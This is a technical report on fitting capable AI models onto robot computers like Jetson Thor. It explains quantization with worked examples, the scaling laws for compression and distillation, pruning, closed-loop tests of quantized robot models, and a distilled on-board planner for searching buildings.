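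Google DeepMind describes the new model as competitive with its larger models on tasks similar to those in its training. It says the model has trouble with tasks unlike its training and with robots that have many joints. The company tested it mainly on standing robots with two arms. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents control of an entire humanoid, including walking and crouching, as a feature of the large model. Figure says that Helix 02 controls a whole humanoid on board, so on-board hardware does not rule out such control.

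The loss therefore seems to be smallest in practised manual work and largest in unfamiliar situations. This is a drawback for a robot that is supposed to have human-level AI, because the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems is what distinguishes it from an ordinary factory robot.

### When the models outgrow the computer

A robot may stay in use for many years with the same computer while the models keep changing. Tesla has already had this problem with its cars. In 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, which would arrive later as a software update. The computer in those cars turned out to be too weak. In 2019 Tesla introduced a new one, now known as Hardware 3, and again told buyers that only the software was missing.

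In 2023, Tesla began fitting its cars with a more powerful computer, Hardware 4, and it designed its newer driving models for it. In January 2025, chief executive Elon Musk conceded on an earnings call that the company would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package. That October, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said Tesla planned to release V14 Lite, a reduced version of its latest software, for Hardware 3 cars in the second quarter of 2026.

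Tesla made its promise before anyone knew how large a model full self-driving would need. A company that sells a robot today and promises human-level AI through a later update would be taking the same risk with even less information. It could reduce the risk by making the computer easy to replace, or by leaving the planning layer on a server, where one upgrade benefits every robot.

### How far is this from human-level work?

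No standard test compares on-board robot models with people across general work, so there is no single number for the gap between them. Scores on LIBERO are a poor substitute. The best version of VOTE completes 98% of LIBERO's tasks, but these are short simulated jobs that the model was trained to do.

Results on real robots are lower, even for large models. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists DeepMind's own figures for its large model on Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot. The robot picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in just 36% of the time, and closed a bin bag in 44% of attempts. Most adults would do all of these tasks almost every time.

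DeepMind's later model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, succeeded 30 to 100% more often than the previous version, depending on the task. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Apollo robots using the model sorted car parts into trays at two Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a summary of a report by Ars Technica. But the model runs on cloud servers rather than on the robot, according to the same article.

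That 4% matters more in longer jobs. Figure's dishwasher demonstration consisted of 61 separate actions. If a robot succeeded at each action 96% of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would finish the job only about 8% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per action. Robots can often try again after a mistake, so the requirement is less strict in practice, but recovery takes judgement, especially after a mistake like breaking a glass.

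These tests also measure mostly manual skill, while human-level AI depends on reasoning, which on-board computers do most slowly. Xu and colleagues tested models of roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters on Thor, which took 20 to 52 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take 20 to 52 seconds. Models of this size are also far less capable than the best chatbots.

Thor does have memory to spare. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, an eighth of the total. A planning model with 40 billion parameters, also at 16 bits, would fit next to it and take up 80 GB, but it would produce at most three or four tokens a second. Quantization would make the planning model smaller and faster, which would help if it could still reason as well.

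## How far can a trained model be shrunk by lower precision and pruning?

Storing a model's parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model almost four times smaller and usually reduces its ability only slightly. Going below 4 bits works much better if developers train the model at low precision than if they compress a finished one. Pruning individual weights shrinks the model only a little further. Removing whole experts could save far more memory, but the loss of ability is harder to predict.

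### Rounding six weights to 4 bits

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a common format uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. It also stores one number, the scale, for each block of neighbouring weights.

1. Find the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and divide it by 7. The result is the scale.
2. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number.
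3. Store the whole numbers at 4 bits each and the scale at 16 bits.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

In the block below, the largest weight is 0.42, so the scale is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored as | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| −0.28 | −4.67 | −5 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
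| 0.19 | 3.17 | 3 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| −0.13 | −2.17 | −2 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The root-mean-square error is about 0.015, or 7% of the typical size of these weights. No error can exceed 0.03, half the distance between two neighbouring values.

A single large weight can spoil a block. If a seventh weight of 2.10 joined these six, the scale would rise to 0.30 and the last three weights in the table would all become zero. Small blocks limit this damage, but each block needs its own scale:

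average bits per weight = bits per rounded weight + bits per scale ÷ weights per block

*1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 64 weights, each with a 16-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Its "4-bit" format therefore takes 4.25 bits per weight, and its "1-bit" format takes 1.25.

With 2 bits, the same method leaves only the values −1, 0 and 1. Dividing by the largest weight would turn most weights into zeros, so developers use the average size of the weights as the scale, which is about 0.19 here. The six weights become 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 and 0. The largest weight comes back as 0.19 instead of 0.42, and the typical error rises from 7% to 48%.

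### Making the errors cancel out

A network multiplies its weights by their inputs and adds up the results, so an error in one weight can cancel an error in another. Suppose the weights −0.28 and 0.08 always receive the same input, so that together they should contribute −0.20 times that input. Plain rounding turns them into −0.30 and 0.06, which together contribute −0.24 times the input.

An error-compensating method rounds the first weight to −0.30, which is 0.02 too low, so it adds 0.02 to the second weight before rounding it. The second weight goes from 0.10 to 0.12, and the sum is −0.18. The second weight is now further from its original value, but the error in the sum has halved.

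GPTQ, a widely used method, does this for whole layers. It runs sample data through the model to learn which inputs rise and fall together. Then it rounds the weights bit by bit and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, to keep this error small:

error = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the original weights, Ŵ is the rounded weights, and X is the sample inputs. Another popular method, AWQ, reduces the rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest inputs by scaling those weights up before rounding.

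These methods need only a finished model and some sample data. According to Maskey and colleagues, the methods can remain competitive down to about 4 bits, but results get worse quickly below that.

### Training with rounded weights

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. It rounds the weights and calculates the model's output with the rounded values.
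2. It works out how each weight should change to improve the output, as if the rounding were not there.
3. It applies these changes to the full-precision copy.

The second step needs this pretence because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. In the example above, a weight of 0.08 rounds to 1, and the rounded value changes to 2 only once the weight passes 0.09. The full-precision copy collects small changes until they add up to enough to change the rounded value. After training, developers discard this copy and keep the rounded weights.

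Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, improved this procedure by ignoring proposed changes to weights with large rounding errors, because the pretence is least accurate for those weights. They also rounded the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass through the network. Their 4-bit models made better predictions than 16-bit models almost four times their size in memory, though the largest model had only 800 million parameters.

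Ternary models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1, so each weight carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, for example, has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. At 1.58 bits each, 2 billion parameters would take up about 0.4 GB, compared with 4 GB at 16 bits. The chip can also add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying it by a weight. But ordinary GPUs have no special circuits for this, so the gain in speed depends on the software.

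Early papers on BitNet claimed little or no loss of accuracy. Maskey and colleagues object that such claims rest mostly on tests of how well the models predict given text, which is easier than writing an answer. They therefore trained three models that take up the same amount of memory, about 7.8 GB each, and tested the models' written answers.

| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
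|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 51.2% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 19.0% | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Tokens per second | 89 | 79 | 61 |

So for a robot with limited memory, a large model with low-precision weights is better than a small model with high-precision ones. Most of the improvement comes from reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of the study's twelve tests, often narrowly, but did worse at maths.

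The comparison holds memory constant, but not training compute. All three models were trained on 150 billion tokens, so the largest took roughly eight times as much arithmetic to train as the smallest. The "1-bit" label also doesn't cover the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which stayed at 16 bits. The model with 31 billion parameters takes up 7.8 GB, an average of about 2 bits per parameter.

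### Compression as a loss of parameters

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, treat compression as if it removed some of a model's parameters. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of training data. Theirs is:

loss ≈ A ÷ (N × ρ)^α + B ÷ D^β + E

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The new term is ρ, the capacity of the number format, which lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.7, a compressed model with 100 billion parameters predicts as well as an uncompressed one with 70 billion trained on the same data.

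To estimate ρ without training a model in every format, Panferov and colleagues store random numbers from a bell curve in the format and measure the average squared error. A second formula converts this error into ρ:

ρ = L × tanh(F × log₁⸝₄(error))^C

L, F and C are constants for each family of formats. Capacity falls as the error grows. This lets chip designers compare new number formats before they build anything.

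Two related studies give values of ρ for specific numbers of bits. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate ρ for each format. Maskey and colleagues used a curve proposed in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). For Maskey and colleagues' best format, the curve is ρ = 1 − e^(−P ÷ 3.32), where P is the average number of bits per weight, including the scale.

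The table also gives the net saving, which is how many times less memory the compressed model needs than a 16-bit model of equal ability. It equals ρ × 16 ÷ bits per weight.

| Bits | ρ, Frantar and colleagues | Net saving | ρ, from the formula of Maskey and colleagues | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 3.7 times | 0.72 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | not tested | | 0.62 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 0.70 | 5.6 times | 0.49 | 3.5 times |
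| 1 | 0.47 | 7.5 times | 0.31 | 4.0 times |

The law therefore predicts that a model keeps 72 to 92% of its effective parameters at 4 bits and 49 to 70% at 2 bits. At 3 bits, the estimate from Frantar and colleagues would presumably fall between their 70% at 2 bits and 92% at 4 bits. The 72% estimate is probably too low, because it comes from the curve by Kumar and colleagues, which Panferov and colleagues found fits poorly at higher precision.

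Suppose 100 GB of Jetson Thor's memory is free for parameters. That holds 50 billion parameters at 16 bits each. By these estimates, a model trained at 1 bit could fit in the same space and match a 16-bit model with 200 to 370 billion parameters.

That is a long extrapolation, because Panferov and colleagues fitted their law to models of 30 to 200 million parameters. They warn that it may need separate fits at 2 bits and below. They also found that 2 bits, not 1, made the best use of memory in the models they studied. The largest model in any of these studies has 31 billion parameters, far fewer than Mistral Large 4.

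The evidence is weakest for reasoning, because none of these studies tested a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small loss of accuracy per token could have a larger effect on the final answer. The 1-bit model's lower maths score may be a sign of this, but a three-point difference on one test is weak evidence.

### Does more training make rounding worse?

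In 2024, Kumar and colleagues reported that rounding a trained model's weights does more damage the more data the model has learned from. Beyond some point, extra training data would make the rounded model worse. This would make it harder to shrink models for robots, because developers train small models on very large amounts of data to make them as capable as possible.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes most of the earlier result to the learning rates that Kumar and colleagues used. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In the open OLMo 2 models, the error from 3-bit rounding grew slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, and jumped when the rate fell steeply. The paper finds the same pattern in other open models, whatever the amount of training data.

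If this is right, developers could make a model easier to compress by changing how they finish its training. They can also avoid the problem by rounding during training. When Frantar and colleagues doubled the training data in two of their low-precision set-ups, ρ stayed almost the same.

### Removing weights, layers and experts

The simplest form of pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. In models that Frantar and colleagues trained this way, removing half the weights reduced the effective parameter count by only 13% (ρ = 0.87), and removing three quarters reduced it by 38% (ρ = 0.62).

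Removing half of a model's weights saves less than half the memory, because the file must also record which weights remain. A simple way to do this is to add one bit per original weight, 1 for "kept" and 0 for "removed". With half the weights removed, a 16-bit model then takes an average of 9 bits per original weight, and a 4-bit model takes 3. A 1-bit model takes 1.5, so the pruned file is larger than the original.

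At the same size, a model that is both pruned and quantized also has little more ability than one that is only quantized. Panferov and colleagues found that when two methods are combined, their capacities multiply. With the values from Frantar and colleagues, removing half the weights of a 4-bit model gives a capacity of 0.92 × 0.87 ≈ 0.80 at 3 bits per weight. Storing all the weights at 3 bits would take the same space and probably give a similar result.

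The saving in time is even smaller on ordinary chips. A GPU reads neighbouring numbers together and multiplies them in blocks, so it can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If half the weights are zero at random positions, only about one in 256 groups of eight is all zeros. Otherwise the chip has to multiply by the zeros anyway or spend time looking up where the remaining weights belong.

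Some NVIDIA GPUs can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This makes the arithmetic faster but removes some useful weights. When Frantar and colleagues tested this pattern on a 100-million-parameter model, the loss rose from 3.224 to 3.274. A looser rule, 64 zeros in every 128 weights, had almost no effect on the loss.

Removing whole layers avoids the problem of scattered zeros. Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the result of the layers before it, so the model can still run when one is missing. Removing a quarter of the layers reduces memory and time by about a quarter. But every token loses the same processing steps, including tokens that need them.

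In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can instead remove the experts that the model rarely uses for a given job. If the experts of Mistral Large 4 hold nearly all its parameters, removing half of them would cut the 4-bit version from 525 GB to just over 260 GB. The model would not generate text any faster, because each token would still pass through as many experts as before. The robot might also lose abilities it needs only occasionally, such as dealing with an unusual accident.

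### Quantized models in control of a robot

A language model can be tested on single answers, but a robot's commands change what its cameras see next, so small errors can build up. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested quantized robot models in this kind of closed loop, running four models through more than 180,000 simulated task attempts on an H100, an L4 (a smaller data-centre GPU) and Jetson Thor.

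π0.5 performed about as well at 4 bits as at 16. With plain rounding to 4 bits, it succeeded in 96.9% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.5% at 16 bits. On LIBERO-plus, which varies conditions such as the lighting, camera angle and wording of the instruction, it scored 86.9%, compared with 86.6%. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding, and two methods designed for robot models did worse on LIBERO-plus.

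Compressing π0.5 to 3 bits with ActQuant, one of the special methods, lowered its success rate from 97.0 to 94.5% on the standard tasks and from 82.9 to 77.6% on the changed ones. Success on the longest standard tasks fell the most, from 93.8 to 87.0%. Plain rounding to 3 bits did about as badly. So 4 bits seems to be the practical limit for robot models that developers compress after training, although even that is too low for some. UniVLA, which generates its commands as tokens, lost up to 4.3 points at 4 bits on the changed tasks.

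A version of π0.5 compressed with AWQ crashed when a single camera image produced a number too large for the 16-bit format, which would have been a serious failure on a real robot. Bukhari and colleagues found no warning of this when they compared the compressed model's commands with the original's on recorded images.

On Thor, quantization reduced memory use but increased running time and energy use. The table shows results for the faster of the two methods used to run the 4-bit models. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

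| Model on Thor | Memory | Time per call | GPU energy per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 16 bits | 7.2 GiB | 186 ms | 202 J |
| π0.5, 4 bits | 3.3–3.5 GiB | 213–216 ms | 220–246 J |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 16 bits | 16.9 GiB | 255 ms | 249 J |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4 bits | 7.0–7.8 GiB | 341–361 ms | 276–318 J |

Quantization never lowered the energy per attempt on Thor. This result comes from only ten attempts per version, but the energy per call also rose in nearly every version measured there.

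The main reason is that the largest part of these models processes hundreds of tokens at once, so its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. Lower-precision weights do not reduce the arithmetic, and the chip has to convert them back to 16 bits first. Memory does limit the part of π0.5 that generates movements, but all the methods tested on this model leave that part at 16 bits. Only the L4, whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic, ran 4-bit models faster than 16-bit ones, by 4 to 14%.

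The sevenfold speed-up that Xu and colleagues achieved for π0.5 on Thor does not contradict this, because much of it may come from the compiler and specialised software they used alongside 4-bit weights. In LoopQ, a compiler alone cut the 16-bit model's running time on Thor from 241 to 126 milliseconds.

To speed up the arithmetic itself, developers must also round the activations and use a chip that calculates directly with the low-precision numbers. Rounding the activations too reduces the model's ability more than rounding the weights alone. When Frantar and colleagues rounded both, ρ was 0.75 at 4 bits, 0.29 at 2 bits and 0.07 at 1 bit.

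Quantization should be more useful for a planning model that reasons in words, because such a model reads its weights again for every token. On a data-centre GPU, Maskey and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter model generated 30 tokens a second at 16 bits, 79 at 4 bits and 120 at 1 bit. The 1-bit weights are almost 13 times smaller than the 16-bit weights, but the model was only four times faster, partly because unpacking them takes time.

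Storing a 40-billion-parameter planning model at 4.25 bits per weight instead of 16 would shrink its weights from 80 GB to about 21 GB. On Thor, its maximum speed would rise from three or four tokens a second to almost 13.

### Why 16 is the limit

These results support cutting the memory of a finished 16-bit model almost fourfold with little loss of ability. They also suggest that a model trained at 1 bit needs four to seven and a half times less memory than a 16-bit model of equal ability. The file can shrink further, but only with a loss of ability.

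Quantization alone can shrink a 16-bit model at most 16 times, because each stored weight needs at least one bit to distinguish between two values. If the scale takes another quarter of a bit per weight, the limit falls to 12.8 times, and keeping some layers at 16 bits lowers it further. Models that already use lower precision can shrink less. For example, rounding could shrink the 4-bit weights in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at most another four times.

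Developers can get below one bit per original weight only by removing weights or letting several share bits. For example, a file could store a list of 16 patterns of eight weights each. A 4-bit label would select the pattern for each group of eight, using half a bit per weight, but the weights in a group could no longer vary independently. Panferov and colleagues trained models in which groups of two or four weights share a label. The capacity of these models levelled off below that of an uncompressed model, even with more bits.

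Pruning scattered weights is a poor way to break the limit. Even with the most compact possible record of their positions, a 1-bit model becomes smaller only after it has lost more than about 77% of its weights. Removing whole layers or experts needs no such record, and the savings multiply:

reduction in memory = 16 ÷ (bits per weight × share of weights kept)

Mistral Large 4 takes up 2,100 GB at 16 bits and would have to shrink by a factor of 21 to fit into 100 GB of Thor's memory. At 1.25 bits per weight it would still need 164 GB. Removing half its weights as well would bring it down to 82 GB, which would fit, but the scaling laws do not cover the removal of experts, so they cannot be used to estimate how much ability would be left.

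## How much of a large model's ability can a small one learn?

A small model can learn much of a large model's skill at a particular kind of work, such as competition maths or searching a building for an object. It learns less of the large model's factual knowledge, and there is little evidence that it matches the large model on tasks unlike those in its training.

The usual method is distillation, in which a large model, the teacher, supplies the training material for a separate small model, the student. Rounding can shrink a 16-bit model by a factor of at most 16, but a student can be any size. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, used a teacher with about 120 billion parameters to train a student 30 times smaller, with 4 billion. Developers can then round the student's weights to shrink it further.

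### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a language model reads text and learns to predict each next token. The text contains only one token at each position, so that token counts as right and all others count as wrong. Distillation replaces this single answer with the teacher's probabilities:

1. The teacher and the student read the same piece of text.
2. The teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
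3. The student does the same.
4. The training program calculates how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters to bring them closer. The teacher doesn't change.

The number that the program tries to reduce is the distillation loss, a sum over all tokens in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

Ordinary training uses the same formula, with a probability of 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token.

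Suppose the training text is "After dinner, the robot put the plates in the dishwasher", and the vocabulary has only four words. Two students have reached the last word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dishwasher | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| sink | 25% | 2% | 24% |
| cupboard | 14% | 2% | 15% |
| piano | 1% | 36% | 1% |
| Ordinary loss | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Distillation loss | | 1.84 | 0.97 |

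Both students give "dishwasher" a probability of 60%, so their ordinary loss is the same, even though student A would often choose "piano" as the place for the plates. A's distillation loss is almost twice B's, and B's is close to the lowest possible.

The two methods also change student A differently. Training raises or lowers each word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. Ordinary training has a target of 0% for "sink", so it makes this sensible answer even less likely, while distillation uses the teacher's 25% as the target and makes it much more likely.

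Ordinary training would eventually correct student A, because over many similar sentences "sink" would turn up about a quarter of the time and "piano" hardly ever. The teacher's probabilities contain this information in a single example, so a student trained on them needs less text to learn it.

### Learning from text the teacher wrote

Many companies don't release their models' full probabilities. Even when they do, the probabilities are hard to compare if the teacher and student divide text into different tokens. Developers can instead have the teacher write answers, discard the bad ones and train the student on the rest as ordinary text. Many answers together still reflect the teacher's probabilities, because a teacher that gives "sink" a probability of 25% writes it about once in four attempts.

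This variant has a weakness that Yan and colleagues call exposure bias. During training, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, and one mistake can lead it into a situation its training didn't cover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

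Distillation can also repair a pruned model. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made a family of small models from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1. The company removed some layers and narrowed the rest, then trained the result to match the original model's probabilities. It repeated these steps to make each smaller model. This took much less computation than training each model from scratch.

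### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tried to predict how good a student will be before anyone trains it. The researchers, most of them at Apple, used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data. In others they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. In simplified form, their law is:

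student's loss = teacher's loss + difficulty of copying the teacher × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

The losses on both sides measure how badly each model predicts real text. The letters mean the same as in the scaling law for compressed models, except that N and D now refer to the student, and γ is another constant. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a big enough student with enough data would match its teacher. The formula fitted the measured losses to within about 1%.

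The teacher's size does not appear in the formula. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if the two teachers predict text equally well.

Better teachers are harder to copy, so a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Suppose a developer switches to a teacher whose loss is 0.10 lower, but the second half of the formula grows by 0.15 because the student can't copy the new teacher as well. The student's loss ends up 0.05 higher.

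Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap between teacher and student is a difference in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that, in practice, the best teacher for a student also depends on how much training the student gets.

According to the law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training stays below a certain amount of data or computing and the teacher already exists or has other uses. The limit on the student's training is higher for larger students. If a developer wants just one small model and would have to train a teacher for it, ordinary training gives a better result for the same total computing.

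A company with a human-level model in its data centre would meet the second condition because it would already have the teacher, and it could sell the same student in every robot. But Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't bring the loss below what ordinary training reaches with enough data. By this measure, distillation lets a small model reach its limit with less compute but does not raise that limit.

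The law has not been fitted to reasoning tasks or to teachers with anywhere near a trillion parameters. A student's skill at maths, for example, could improve more than its average loss on web text suggests.

### Can a teacher be too good?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for the capacity gap in reasoning. They had different teachers write out solutions to 7,500 maths problems, then trained ten students on those solutions. They compared long solutions, full of backtracking and checks, with short ones, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters with one that had 3 billion. The table gives the six Qwen students' average scores on five maths tests.

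| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. Only the two smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. Li and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter student on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, and its score rose to 45.9.

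In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated these experiments and also tested the students before distillation. They found that most students had been better at maths before distillation than after it, so the original study had mostly compared how much harm different teachers did. The original study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's advantages.

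Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher teach with every problem it had solved. Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks, and eight of those still showed signs of a capacity gap between teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters. But where the two teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one produced students at least as good as the weaker one's.

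Other studies find the problem mainly in very small students. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs on maths. A student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. A 14-billion student improved steadily with larger teachers, from 77.7% to 87.3%. These were single runs, so the differences of one or two points for the smallest student could be partly chance.

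The training method matters too. *SOD* (2026) reports that under standard on-policy distillation, a 0.6-billion-parameter student that uses software tools did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher gave better results than the smaller one after the developers reduced the weight of steps where its guidance was unreliable.

How well a teacher suits its student can matter more than the teacher's score. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) paired the same student, which scored 41.6% on competition maths, with three different teachers. The student closed 80% of the gap with a teacher that scored 60.5%, but only 9% of the gap with one that scored 62.0%. With the strongest teacher, which scored 71.1%, it closed 26%.

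A robot maker would therefore have to try several teachers. Jetson Thor has room for students far larger than 3 billion parameters, which makes the capacity gap less of a problem. But none of these experiments used a teacher as far ahead of its student as a human-level model might be.

### Which reasoning skills transfer?

Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student model that achieved some of the strongest results for its size. They used about 448,000 answers from a teacher model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They started with the answers the teacher was most likely to give, which are easier to learn, and then added more varied ones. Finally, they had the teacher rewrite the second part of some of the student's failed attempts.

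| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 47.4% | 83.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 35.1% | 67.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 62.5% | 68.4% |

The student did better in maths than a much larger NVIDIA model with 253 billion parameters, which scored 72.5%, but worse in science, where the NVIDIA model scored 76.0%. Yan and colleagues point out that the science test puts small models at a disadvantage because it relies heavily on facts stored in a model's parameters. Whether a model can keep its ability to reason without storing most of those facts is a separate question.

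Part of the gain came from teaching the student to write out long solutions, which the starting model did not normally do. Another version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, which its developers had trained to reason at length, already scored 81.3% on the maths test and 65.8% on the science test. The student scored only two to three points higher.

Long solutions are also a problem on a robot. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 102,400 tokens per maths answer. On Thor, a 16-bit model of this size would need at least 50 minutes to write an answer that long.

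*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines what smaller student models learn from a teacher with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used two versions of on-policy distillation, one in which the models reason at length and one in which they answer directly. The scores are averages over three maths tests.

| Model | Score with long reasoning | Share of teacher's score | Score with direct answers | Share of teacher's score |
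|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion | 85.7% | | 59.5% | |
| Student, 4 billion | 65.1% | 76% | 54.9% | 92% |
| Student, 1.7 billion | 39.2% | 46% | 44.0% | 74% |
| Student, 0.6 billion | 29.4% | 34% | 32.8% | 55% |

The two smaller students scored higher when they answered directly. The two versions started with differently prepared students, so the comparison is inexact, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that long reasoning suits larger students.

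The students mostly became more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time. After distillation, each student's score on a single attempt was always lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. But the 4-billion-parameter student also learned to solve new problems on the hardest test, where the share it could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

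The smallest students also failed to learn when to stop reasoning. When a student's answer ran too long, the teacher almost never gave a high probability to stopping at any point in it, so the student got no signal to finish. Late in training, the 4-billion-parameter student finished its reasoning within the limit in 23% of practice answers, and the 0.6-billion-parameter student in only 2%. Many unfinished answers contained the correct value early but continued reasoning for thousands of tokens.

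For a robot, failing to finish a plan can be as bad as making a wrong one. A small model trained to copy a teacher's reasoning may therefore also need training that rewards short answers.

### LocalNav: a search robot without the cloud

In *LocalNav*, Baumann, Boyle and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich added such a reward to a robot's planning model. They wanted the robot to search an unfamiliar building for an object named in ordinary language, using only an onboard Jetson Orin.

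Separate software builds a map of the rooms and objects the robot has seen. At each decision, the planning model receives this map as text and a camera image. It chooses one of four actions: go to an object, explore a room, look for new rooms, or report that it has found the target. Another program steers the robot to the chosen place.

Baumann and colleagues used three large cloud models as planners and recorded their answers in successful searches. They collected only about 500 examples from each model, then trained a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3.5-4B, on them. The table shows results from 3,000 simulated searches per model.

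| Planning model | Successful searches | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (cloud) | 41.6% | 206, without hidden reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cloud) | 39.7% | 606 |
| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | 38.0% | 286 |
| Student before training | 26.0% | 510 |
| Student distilled from GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 276 |
| Student distilled from Gemini | 30.6% | 245 |
| Student distilled from Claude | 35.2% | 487 |
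| The same, with practice in the simulator | 37.4% | 424 |
| The same, with practice and a reward for short answers | 35.5% | 165 |
| The short-answer version at about 4 bits | 34.5% | 203 |

The best teacher, Claude, was again not the best cloud model. Claude wrote the longest answers, which may have given the student more to learn from. Students trained on shortened answers from Claude reached only 31.0 to 32.7%, which fits this explanation.

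Imitating Claude closed about two thirds of the gap between the untrained student and Claude. Practice in the simulator then improved the student further by letting it learn from the results of its own actions. At each decision the student proposed four answers, the simulator carried out all of them, and training favoured the ones that brought the robot closer to its goal.

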